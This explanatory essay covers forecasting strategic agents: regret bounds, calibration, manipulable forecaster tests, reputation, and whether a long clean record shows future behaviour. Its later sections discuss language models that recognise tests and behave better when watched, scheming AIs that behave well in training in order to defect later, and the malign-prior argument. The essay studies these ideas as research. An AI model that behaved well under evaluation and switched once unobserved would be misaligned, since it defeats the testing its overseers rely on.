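A player in Wyeth and colleagues' known games forecasts its opponents but treats its own policy as given. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) include the predictor in what it predicts. Each hypothesis describes a universe containing the predictor, its surroundings and any other agents. The predictor forecasts its own actions as well as its observations, and gives more starting weight to universes with shorter programs.

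This preference favours worlds with similar agents, because one piece of program can describe several of them. Suppose Ann's and Ben's policies each take 100 bits to describe. If the policies have nothing in common, describing both takes about 200 bits. If they are the same, one description plus an instruction to use it twice might take 105 bits. By the usual regret bound, a predictor of both players' moves then loses at most about 105 bits more than somebody who knew the policies, instead of 200. What Ann learns about her own behaviour helps her predict Ben.

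Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal mixture of this kind, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They give two reasons to expect similarities between agents in practice. Agents may have a common origin, like organisms that share genes or AI systems built from the same base model, or they may have independently found the same solution to a similar task. If Ben is unlike Ann, the record will count against the hypothesis that they are the same, and the predictor will have lost only a few bits by considering it.

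The predictor's view of itself also affects its decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Classical game theory recommends defection even when the players are exact copies, because neither player's choice causes the other's. An agent that predicts itself and its copy together treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so it cooperates. This approach is called evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts, but defenders of causal decision theory reject it.

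Their agents therefore don't always converge to an ordinary equilibrium. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agents approach a state in which each does nearly the best it can given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. To ensure that the hypotheses include the true universe, Meulemans and colleagues construct a universal predictor that can forecast universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that this predictor, an alternative to the reflective oracle, exists.

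### One oracle for everyone

Two players can each consult a reflective oracle and still predict each other wrongly if their oracles differ. Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet at one of two cafés and can't communicate. There are three equilibria: both go to the first café, both go to the second, or each tosses a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every equilibrium, some oracle leads players to it. If Ann consults an oracle for the first café and Ben consults one for the second, they go to different cafés, each certain of meeting the other.

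Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that assuming all players share one oracle is hard to justify. They suggest that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, who have similar expectations of each other. An observer can't assume this about an unfamiliar opponent, and an opponent who gains from the observer's mistakes has no reason to adopt the observer's conventions.

Nobody can use these constructions directly to make forecasts. A program's estimates of a suitable oracle, like those of the universal mixture, come with no indication of their accuracy. The convergence theorem for repeated games guarantees that play will eventually approach equilibrium, but doesn't specify by which round. An observer of a fifty-round match would learn more from a simple model of how the agent has reacted so far.

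Even a perfect self-consistent forecast may be of little use against an evader. The oracle's answers correctly imply that the evader will output 1 with probability one half, but a forecast of one half gives the observer no advantage in matching pennies. The turnout forecast of 40 is more useful because the voters are trying to avoid queues, not to prove the forecaster wrong.

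## The case for randomised forecasts that assume nothing about the agent

An observer can predict without a model of the agent by choosing a set of predictors and trying to make only slightly more mistakes than the best of them, whatever the agent outputs. None of the predictors has to be right about the agent, and the agent may be an evader. Computer scientists call this prediction with expert advice, where the "experts" are the predictors. It limits only the observer's regret, meaning the number of mistakes beyond those of the best predictor, so the observer can still predict badly if every predictor in the set does.

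### Following one of 1,000 predictors

The standard method is the exponentially weighted forecaster, or Hedge. For guesses of 0 or 1, it works as follows:

1. Give each of the $N$ predictors a starting weight of $1/N$.
2. In each round, draw one predictor at random, with probability equal to its weight, and make the guess it recommends.
3. After the agent's move, multiply the weight of every predictor that was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

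After $n$ rounds, the observer's expected number of mistakes exceeds the best predictor's by at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{n\eta}{8}.$$

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this bound from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. The best learning rate is $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/n}$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln N}$. With 1,000 predictors and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 186 extra mistakes. Each mistake reduces a predictor's weight by about 7%. A million predictors would raise the bound only to 263. If the observer doesn't know how long play will last, a learning rate that falls over time gives a bound of $\sqrt{n \ln N}$, as *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves.

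The proof tracks what the total weight would be without the rescaling. If the predictors that are wrong in some round hold a share $r$ of the weight, the observer is wrong with probability $r$, and step 3 multiplies the total by $1 - r + re^{-\eta}$, which is at most $e^{-\eta r + \eta^2/8}$. After $n$ rounds the total is therefore at most $e^{-\eta R + n\eta^2/8}$, where $R$ is the sum of the observer's probabilities of being wrong. A predictor with $M$ mistakes still has weight $e^{-\eta M}/N$, which can't exceed the total. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound, and no step depends on how the agent chose its outputs.

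No method could guarantee a much smaller gap between its own mistakes and those of the best predictor. If the agent tosses a fair coin and 1,000 predictors guess independently at random, the luckiest one makes about 160 fewer mistakes than average in 10,000 rounds, and nobody can tell in advance which one it will be.

Like Hutter's error bounds for the universal mixture, this bound grows in proportion to the largest stake, so it gives little protection against an agent that changes its behaviour when the stakes rise.

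### Why the draw has to stay hidden

Suppose the only predictors are "always 0" and "always 1", and the observer follows whichever has more weight instead of drawing at random. An evader that can run this rule makes the observer wrong in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, the better predictor is right at least 500 times, because one of the two is right in each round, so the observer's regret is at least 500. The same bound holds for any other deterministic rule the evader can run.

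With random draws, the regret bound for these two predictors is 19. The bound holds even if the evader knows the rule and all the weights, as *PDE approach to the problem of online prediction with expert advice* (2017) assumes, provided it doesn't see the current draw. If the observer will guess 1 with probability 0.6, the evader does best to output 0, but the observer is still right 40% of the time. An evader that saw the draw before moving could contradict it as easily as a deterministic guess. The observer must therefore draw from a source that the evader can't reproduce, which rules out a pseudo-random generator whose starting value the evader knows.

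In matching pennies, this observer loses at most about 37 pennies on average over 1,000 rounds, whatever the agent does. A player who tosses a fair coin would break even on average, but couldn't exploit an agent's weakness. If 700 of the agent's 1,000 moves are 1s, and the agent doesn't react to the guesses, the observer wins at least 363 pennies on average. Someone who knew the more common move in advance and always guessed it would win 400.

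### Where short rules have an advantage

The predictors need not start with equal weights. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) describes the method with any positive starting weights. Replacing $1/N$ with $w(i)$ in the proof gives a regret relative to predictor $i$ of at most

$$\frac{-\ln w(i)}{\eta} + \frac{n\eta}{8}.$$

The observer can therefore use Solomonoff's weights, $2^{-K(i)}$, which favour predictors with short programs. With the learning rate from the example, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 140 extra mistakes relative to a 5-bit rule and 1,025 relative to a 100-bit rule. A complicated rule that predicts much better than the short ones will still end up with more weight. Which rules count as short depends on the programming language, as with the universal mixture.

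This method becomes the universal mixture if the observer uses log loss, averages the predictors' probabilities instead of drawing one predictor, and sets $\eta = 1$. Step 3 is then Bayes' rule, and the regret bound is the mixture's usual one, $-\ln w(i)$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that the guarantee for averaging holds with certainty, while the one for random draws holds on average over those draws. Averaging isn't enough in matching pennies, because the observer has to play 0 or 1 and can't play 0.6.

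### Calibrated forecasts against an evader

Randomising also helps a forecaster who states probabilities. Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated on every sequence, but Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can.

Belot's example of snow that falls exactly when its forecast probability is below one half shows the difference randomising makes. Suppose the forecaster draws either 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability, and the weather is settled before the draw. An adversary can no longer put all the snow on the days with low forecasts. If the adversary makes it snow on half the days, it will snow on about half the days with each forecast, so each forecast is off by about 0.05. If it snows more often than that, the forecaster raises both numbers.

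Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof from 1995 that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the agent's strategy. If the forecaster knew the agent's mixed strategy, it could achieve calibration by announcing the true probability in each round, rounded to a fixed grid. So for every mixed strategy, some forecasting rule works. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, there is then a single randomised rule that works against every strategy.

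Hart shows that $N^3$ rounds are enough for a calibration error of at most $1/N$. An error of 0.1 takes up to 1,000 rounds, and an error of 0.01 takes up to a million. Over $T$ rounds, the total error is on the order of $T^{2/3}$, and nobody improved this rate for more than two decades. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, lower the exponent to about 0.663. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the total error from 10,000 to about 9,500, so the progress is mostly theoretical.

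In all these results, the agent moves before it sees which forecast was drawn, so they don't cover the officials who order social distancing after reading the published Covid forecast.

### Choosing forecasts that nobody can bet against

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's *Defensive forecasting* reaches similar guarantees through an imaginary gambler, Sceptic, who bets against the forecasts. In each round, Sceptic announces a stake $S(p)$ for every forecast $p$ the forecaster might make. If the forecast is $p$ and the outcome is $y$, Sceptic wins $S(p)(y-p)$. A positive stake is a bet that $y=1$, and a negative stake is a bet that $y=0$.

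If the stake varies continuously with $p$, the forecaster can always stop Sceptic from gaining:

- If $S(p) = 0$ for some $p$, forecast that $p$, and Sceptic wins nothing.
- If $S(p)$ is positive everywhere, forecast 1. Since $y - 1$ is never positive, Sceptic can't win.
- If $S(p)$ is negative everywhere, forecast 0.

By Takemura's lemma, which *Predictions as statements and decisions* proves for more general outcomes, the forecaster can keep Sceptic's capital from ever increasing. The forecaster can choose a Sceptic whose bets would make money if the forecasts had a particular fault. For calibration, Sceptic might bet on 1 when the forecast is near 0.3 if 1s have so far been too common after such forecasts. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the method as making predictions "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes".

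If Sceptic's stake jumps from positive to negative at some forecast, there may be no $p$ at which it is zero. The forecaster then has to randomise between forecasts on either side of the jump. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Leonid Levin with essentially introducing the continuous version, and Foster and Vohra with the randomised one.

*Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) shows that the method still bounds the regret when each predictor's advice depends continuously on the forecast the observer is about to make. An observer could therefore include predictors that describe how the agent will respond to each possible forecast, if that response has no jumps.

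### Calibration without knowledge

A calibrated forecaster may know almost nothing about the agent. If an agent alternates between 0 and 1, as rain does in an example from Foster and Hart (2023), a forecaster who always gives 1 a probability of one half is calibrated but does not predict the alternation. The average squared error of a forecast, known as the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the frequency of 1s in the rounds where the forecaster used it. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes vary among rounds with the same forecast. Lower scores are better.

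| Forecast | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 before each 0, 1 before each 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 before each 0, 0.9 before each 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't reflect the pattern. The third forecast, based on an example in Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011), is far more useful, even though it is slightly miscalibrated.

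A stricter test could check the forecasts separately after each 0 and after each 1, which would expose the constant forecast. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomising forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks, including every check that a computer program can carry out. Foster and Vohra explain that these forecasts agree with the past record but may still be wrong about what comes next. Agreement with future outcomes is a stronger property, called merging, and requires passing every possible check, not just a countable list.

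Foster and Hart recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score. They also describe "calibeating", an easy way to gain calibration without losing what a good forecaster knows. The observer finds the earlier rounds in which the other forecaster gave the same forecast as in the current round, and forecasts the average outcome of those rounds. With the third forecast in the table, the observer would soon forecast 0 instead of 0.1 and 1 instead of 0.9. An observer can therefore use a simple model of the agent to find patterns, and correct the model's probabilities afterwards.

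Calibration has some value for decisions. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run, for any bounded payoffs. However, this is ordinary regret, and an observer who acts on a constant forecast of 0.5 still wins only half the rounds against the alternating agent.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A sceptical client might test whether a forecaster understands the agent by comparing the average forecast with the overall frequency of 1s. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how to pass this very simple test without knowing anything about the agent. The forecaster starts with 0.5, then forecasts 1 whenever the forecasts so far have been too low on average and 0 whenever they have been too high. The sum of the forecasts then always differs from the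 sum of the outcomes by exactly 0.5, so after 100 rounds the averages differ by 0.005. The forecaster passes even against an evader that makes every forecast after the first completely wrong by producing a 1 after each forecast of 0 and a 0 after each forecast of 1.

Better tests have the same weakness. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) considers any test over a fixed number of rounds that is unlikely to fail a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. He proves that a forecaster who knows the test, but nothing about the source, can pass it with high probability on every sequence. Against any known mixture of sources, a forecaster could pass with high probability by announcing the mixture's probabilities. The minimax theorem then implies that some randomised way of forecasting passes with high probability whatever the source.

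Olszewski and Sandroni extend this to tests that may reject a forecaster at any finite time, as long as the rejection depends only on the outcomes and forecasts so far. Shmaya (2008) drops the requirement that a rejection come after finitely many rounds.

The client can do better by asking for the forecaster's whole theory in advance, including what it would predict after outcomes that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. But Foster and Vohra warn that a related test may take an extremely long time to catch an ignorant forecaster.

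Limits on computing power also help the client. Foster and Vohra describe a fast test, devised by Fortnow and Vohra, that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers. The outcomes encode a number and then its factors, and a forecaster fails unless they give a high probability to the correct factors when they appear. The client can also replace the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) shows that such a contract can attract experts who can gather information while charlatans turn it down.

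These theorems guarantee forecasts with a certain property against any agent, which is enough for an observer who wants only that property. But because the guarantee holds against any agent, a well-calibrated record does not prove that the forecaster has understood the agent.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

The main objection to regret guarantees is that an adaptive agent might have acted differently if the observer had used another predictor. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) therefore defines policy regret, which compares the observer's loss with the loss the observer would have had by using that predictor from the start.

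The difference can be large. Suppose an observer plays 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an agent that cooperates first and then copies the observer's last move. The table gives the observer's winnings in pennies.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Observer cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Observer defects | 5 | 1 |

An observer who always defects wins 5 pennies in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 1,004 in total. Against the moves the agent actually made, always cooperating would have won only 3 pennies, so the observer's ordinary regret is zero. But if the observer had always cooperated, the agent would have cooperated too, and the observer would have won 3,000 pennies, so the policy regret is 1,996.

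An observer who always cooperates has zero policy regret relative to the two constant policies. The observer's ordinary regret is 2,000 pennies, because always defecting would have won 5,000 if the agent had still cooperated in every round. Minimising ordinary regret would therefore move the observer away from cooperation, which is the better policy. The exponentially weighted forecaster does this here, because defecting wins more in each round whatever the agent's current move. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

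Arora and colleagues prove that no method can keep policy regret low against every adaptive agent. The agent in their proof remembers the observer's first move. If it was one particular move, the observer loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. With two possible moves, the observer makes one of them first with probability at least one half, and the agent can punish that one. The expected policy regret over 1,000 rounds is then at least about 500. The ordinary regret is zero, because nothing the observer does after the first round changes its losses.

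### Agents with short memories

A guarantee is possible if the agent's behaviour depends only on the observer's last $m$ moves, besides the current one. Arora and colleagues divide the $T$ rounds into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ greater than $m$. The observer draws one move at the start of each block, repeats it throughout the block, and updates the weights only at the end, using the average loss. If the original method has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret relative to any constant move is at most

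$$\tau\,R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is the regret over the blocks. The second accounts for the first $m$ rounds of each block, when the agent is still reacting to the previous block, and the third for any rounds left over at the end.

The agent in the prisoner's dilemma remembers one move, so $m = 1$. With blocks of 47 rounds, cooperating for a block after a block of defection wins 138 pennies, while defecting for a block after a block of cooperation wins 51. The observer can now see that cooperating wins more, which single rounds didn't show.

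Arora and colleagues apply this to EXP3, a version of the exponentially weighted forecaster for players who see only the result of the move they made. With two moves, losses between 0 and 1 and $m = 1$, the main term of the bound is about 43,000 over a million rounds, or 4% of the greatest possible loss. Over 1,000 rounds it is 427, or 43%. Over fifty rounds it exceeds the greatest possible loss of 50, so the bound guarantees nothing.

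Repeating a move for a whole block also makes the observer easy to exploit in matching pennies. An agent that remembers the observer's last move can win every round of a block after the first. The theorem still holds, because an observer who always played the same move would do at least as badly, but one who flipped a fair coin each round would do much better than either.

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) combines expert advice with a universal class of predictors for agents that react to the observer's moves. The method performs, in a certain sense, almost as well as any computable strategy, but Poland and Hutter describe its worst-case convergence as very slow.

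## Whether a long record shows what the agent will do next

A club's treasurer has accounted for every penny for ten years. She may be honest, or she may be waiting for a sum large enough to be worth stealing. Both explanations predict ten clean years, so the club can't tell from the accounts alone which is right.

Defenders of universal prediction rely on long records because the mixture's total regret stays bounded however long play lasts. Sceptics object that a strategic agent may keep its record clean so that others will trust it.

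### Two rules that agree on the past

Let A be the agent's usual output. Compare the rule "always A" with the rule "A until condition C, then something else", and suppose that C has not yet occurred. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(\text{until } C \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{always} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{until } C)}{P(\text{always})} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{until } C)}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{always})}.$$

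Both rules give the record the same probability, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds never change. If C adds 10 bits to the description, the odds start at 1 to 1,024 and stay there even after a million observations. The observer's confidence in "always A" comes entirely from the preference for short descriptions.

A long record does rule out triggers for dishonesty that have already occurred without causing it. If the treasurer once held £10,000 overnight and returned it, the club can drop the rule "honest until she holds £10,000". The record is also evidence against random lapses. If she has some fixed but unknown chance of stealing each month, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 122 for next month after 120 clean months, and 1 in 1,202 after 1,200.

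The 10-bit penalty applies to one condition, and there are many possible conditions. Suppose the words "until" and "then something else" take 3 bits, and a prefix code names the condition. By Kraft's inequality, all the switching rules together have at most an eighth of the weight of "always A". An observer who considers only "always A" and the switching rules could therefore find each switching rule very unlikely and still give a probability of up to 11% that the agent follows one of them.

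The penalty also depends on the language in which the rules are written. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. In ordinary English, "grue" needs a longer definition that mentions the date, but in a language where "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" are basic words, "green" does. More data usually makes the choice of language matter less, but it can't help here, because every observation before the date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

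### When the surprise comes and what it costs

If C finally occurs and the agent switches, an observer who considered only the two rules loses about 10 bits in that round and almost nothing before it. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits only the total loss, so all of it can occur in a single round.

The problem is worse when the observer would lose much more from a wrong forecast than it would gain from a right one. Suppose C is about to occur, and trusting the agent wins the observer 1 penny if the agent keeps to A and costs 2,000 pennies if it switches. If the odds that it switches are 1 to 1,024, the observer expects to lose 0.95 of a penny by trusting it. The observer should refuse, even though the forecast "A" is more than 99.9% likely to be right, and a longer clean record wouldn't change the calculation.

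*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes such a switch as an error "carefully placed to do the most damage". The essay also considers how long an observer would have to wait to rule one out. Some programs of length $L$ print only 1s at first but eventually print a 0. Let $BB(L)$ be the largest number of 1s that any of them prints before its first 0. An observer who can't read the code must see more than $BB(L)$ 1s in a row to be certain that a program of that length will never print a 0. This number, a form of the Busy Beaver function, grows faster than any function a program can compute. Averaging over all programs of length $L$ doesn't help, because there are only exponentially many of them, and dividing by their number still leaves something that grows faster than any computable function. Limiting computation doesn't help either,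 because a slightly longer program can print 1s for far longer before it switches.

This is a worst case, and most observers don't need certainty. Short programs still deserve more trust because they have less room for a built-in exception.

### When the conditional rule is the shorter one

The exception doesn't always need its own line in the description. The description could list separate rules for the treasurer's conduct, such as recording every receipt and banking cash on the same day, or it could state a goal that the conduct follows from. The code lengths below are invented for illustration.

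| Description of the treasurer | Length | When a very large sum arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules of honest bookkeeping | 180 bits | stays honest |
| The same twelve rules until a large sum arrives | 190 bits | steals it |
| A planner that wants to get rich | 140 bits | steals it |
| A planner that wants the club to do well | 145 bits | stays honest |

Adding an exception to the honest list makes it 10 bits longer, so the list without the exception is 1,024 times more probable. But the planner that wants to get rich is 40 bits shorter than the honest list, which makes it about a trillion times more probable. It keeps honest books because dismissal would cost it future income, and it steals when the sum exceeds that income. Its description doesn't need a separate exception for stealing because the switch follows from its goal.

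The club's prediction therefore depends on which goal is shorter to describe. The two goals differ by only 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1, and small changes in the description language could reverse that. The record doesn't help because both planners kept identical books. More generally, behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goal from its rationality.

### Reputation in economics

Economists have worked out when a strategic agent should keep its record clean. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson study a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals, one in each town. Each rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the store either starts a price war or gives way. Giving way is cheaper for an ordinary store, but the rivals think there is a small chance that the store is committed to starting a price war whatever the cost.

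Suppose a rival gains a penny if the store gives way and loses a penny in a price war, and the store values keeping a rival out more than it minds a price war. Suppose also that the chance the store is a committed fighter is 1 in 1,025, which corresponds to a 10-bit penalty. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, even an ordinary store would fight any early rival to protect its reputation. Rivals foresee this, so they stay out until only ten towns are left, whether the store started with 100 towns or 10,000.

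The rivals would learn nothing from an early price war, since both kinds of store would start one. An ordinary store sometimes gives way in the last ten towns, so each price war there roughly doubles the chance that the store is a committed fighter. Good behaviour is evidence only in rounds where an impostor might have behaved differently. Kreps and Wilson, working with Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, found similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player may cooperate until near the end if its opponent thinks it might sincerely reciprocate.

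These players all know when the game ends. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson consider a game without an end, where the others see only noisy signs of what the agent does. For example, a club may see discrepancies in its accounts but be unable to tell theft from honest mistakes. Cripps and his coauthors prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent can't keep a false reputation forever if keeping it up goes against its immediate interest.

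Once the club is almost sure that the treasurer is honest, one more discrepancy hardly changes its opinion, so she is tempted to steal a little. If she does this often, the discrepancies add up. Suppose honest books show a discrepancy in 10% of checks and hers show one in 12%. Each check then gives the club about 0.003 bits of evidence against her on average, so overcoming a 10-bit presumption of honesty takes about 3,300 checks, or nine years of daily checks.

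A long record is informative here because the agent cheats throughout it. The theorem assumes that the players face the same game in every round, so it offers little assurance when one prize is much larger than the others. For example, a treasurer might steal nothing until an unusually large sum arrives, and the record before then would show no discrepancies.

### Agents that recognise a test

An observer could try to simulate condition C, for example by leaving the treasurer alone with a large sum while hidden cameras record her. This works only if she can't tell the test from the real situation. If her rule is "honest while anyone is watching", every test she recognises will add a clean entry to the record without showing what she would do in condition C.

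Tests become useful again if a dishonest agent sometimes fails to recognize them. Suppose it mistakes a tenth of tests for real opportunities and misbehaves in them. It then passes 100 tests with probability $0.9^{100}$, about 1 in 38,000, so a clean record gives about 15 bits of evidence against the dishonest rule. If it mistakes only one test in a thousand, it passes all 100 with probability 0.90, and the record gives almost no evidence against the rule. An agent can lower its error rate by misbehaving only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it, but it then passes up some real opportunities.

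This problem already arises with language models. AI developers and outside researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they recognise a test. Good test results may therefore overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. These findings don't show that the models are waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, since a model may have learned to be careful around anything that looks like a test without any further plan.

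A model that deliberately behaved well in order to act differently later would need to be able to spot tests. It would also need to expect the threat of modification to end at some point, as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out. It is unlikely to discover this by trial and error, so it would have to work it out by reasoning or start with some belief in it. The belief need not be true. *Embedded Agency* discusses repeatedly simulating the end of training as a countermeasure, so that the model can never be sure training has really ended. According to the essay, this probably would not work well enough, because a single undetected switch at a critical moment could matter more than all the simulations the model passed.

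### Whether simplicity favours a hidden condition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the case for such behaviour in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He considers an argument that applies the treasurer's table to neural networks. Many goals would lead a capable model to behave well in training so that it could pursue them later, and some of those goals may be simpler than the one its trainers intended. If training favours simple models, it may therefore favour a model that schemes in this way.

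Carlsmith takes the argument seriously but suspects that the saving is small. A model that can please its trainers must already represent what they want, so making that its goal requires only a pointer to that representation. Picking out one of a million concepts takes at most 20 bits. The schemer also has to keep working out when to behave well, and training might put that computation to better use.

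Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this way of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that a similar count would imply that neural networks fail on all new data, because the vast majority of functions that fit the training examples go wrong elsewhere. In practice, networks often do well on new data. Belrose and Pope also object to treating a goal as a separate component of a network that could have any content. Training adjusts the numbers in a network of fixed size and does not search through programs in order of length.

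Their objection shows that nobody can infer a network's behaviour from the lengths of English descriptions. It is less reassuring about how a network will behave in a condition that never occurs in training. Networks do well on new data that resemble the old, but both rules predict that. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* summarises an argument by Evan Hubinger, who concludes that observing a model's behaviour can't settle whether it is deceptive. Researchers also need to know which of several equally well-behaved models training tends to produce. Experiments on training can help answer that for neural networks, even when the model's own record can't.

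### Agents among the hypotheses

So far the strategic agent has been the source. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal mixture also contains strategic agents among its hypotheses, and that these may predict well for a long time in order to mislead the observer later. People call this the malign prior argument, after the prior, or starting weights, of the mixture. Mark Xu sets out the steps in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020):

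1. The mixture penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that simulates a whole universe can have a large weight.
2. In some simple universes, beings with goals evolve and gain control of their surroundings.
3. These beings notice that their physics is simple, and realise that a program simulating their universe and reading symbols from some part of it is one of the mixture's hypotheses.
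4. They work out where observers elsewhere use the mixture for important decisions, and arrange for those symbols to match what the observers see. Their program therefore keeps its weight.
5. When an important decision comes, they change the symbols to produce a forecast that serves their own goals.

Xu estimates the size of such a program from the Game of Life, Dennett's example of a grid of cells. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading off symbols. He rounds the total up to 16, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. An observer's data may take a million bytes to describe by the time of an important decision. The code for a universe with intelligent life could therefore be a very small part of any program that fits those data.

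The inhabitants can also concentrate on predicting well in worlds where the observer's universal machine happens to make their own universe simple, and on decisions that are important. Xu guesses that one in a million to one in a billion worlds are like this, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating this way gives the inhabitants an advantage of 30 to 40 bits over a program that spreads its probability over every world and decision. The argument is very sensitive to these guesses, because an error of 10 bits in either direction changes the odds a thousandfold.

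### Objections to the malign prior argument

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then misleads must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program contains only the physics that produced its inhabitants. The switch to misleading follows from their goals, as with the treasurer who wants to get rich, so it doesn't have to be written into the program.

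The inhabitants might also be unable to carry out the plan. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the universal mixture, so beings inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does, at least in the strict sense. Defenders answer that rough knowledge of the mixture could be enough to influence it. The simplest places to read symbols from may also be out of the inhabitants' reach. In the Game of Life, for instance, a program might read a cell from the first step, long before any life exists. Christiano replies that honest programs face the same problem, since a program that predicts one person's typing also has to specify an awkward place and starting time.

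*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* offers a different defence. It argues that a hypothesis loses accuracy whenever it misleads, so the predictor with the lowest loss on all the data it ever receives will be harmless. That is true of the best predictor in hindsight, but the observer has to choose a hypothesis before the critical round, when the misleading one has not yet made any mistakes.

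The same issue came up in the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). One reader proposed limiting the mixture to programs below a certain length and running time, which would still leave its total loss bounded. Another replied that hypotheses with goals can satisfy the same bound, because they can choose when to make their few deliberate errors.

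### Proposed remedies

The most discussed remedy is to penalise running time. The speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This would add about 100 bits for a program that simulates a universe for $10^{30}$ steps, but only 20 for a direct predictor that needs a million steps. The 80-bit difference could easily outweigh the advantage that Xu estimates. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* defends such a combined penalty. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that Christiano's argument depends on an uncomputable limit, so faster approximations of the mixture could be harmless.

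Critics reply that a misleading hypothesis could reason abstractly about what distant beings would probably do instead of simulating a universe step by step, and that such reasoning can be both short and fast (*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*). *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* covers a related dispute about whether a severe time penalty would prevent deception. The penalty might rule out the extra thinking that deception needs, but on a wide enough range of tasks the fastest short program may be one that itself learns, and the program it learns could be deceptive. A strict time limit also excludes accurate physics, because simulating our universe in detail would take far too long.

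An observer could instead look inside the leading hypothesis, extract the part that predicts and discard the part with goals. This is plausible if the program has a separate prediction module, but much harder if the predictor resembles a brain inside a simulated world, where knowledge and goals may not be cleanly separated. Christiano has suggested giving the observer a better prior from the start. The inner agents gain weight because they reason about the world better than a random choice of program does, and they would lose that advantage if the observer reasoned equally well.

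Xu also considers choosing the universal machine at random, for example by using precise historical details that take a lot of computation to simulate. Inhabitants of other universes then couldn't tell which machine to target. Like a forecaster's hidden random draw, this fails if the other side can reproduce the choice.

Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, argues that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's mixture. She expects it in any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and forms hypotheses directly about its own observations. Such a reasoner needs to explain why it sees the world from one particular place, and "somebody is simulating this place" can be a short explanation. In the replies, another reader doubts that a sensible reasoner would ever trust such speculation enough to act on it.

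### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wyeth was originally sceptical. He thought that if the mixture gives a high probability to being in a simulation, perhaps that is the right conclusion and the observer should take it seriously. To discuss the argument, he imagined two universes. In Predictoria, an observer uses the mixture, and in Adversaria, a civilisation wants to influence that observer.

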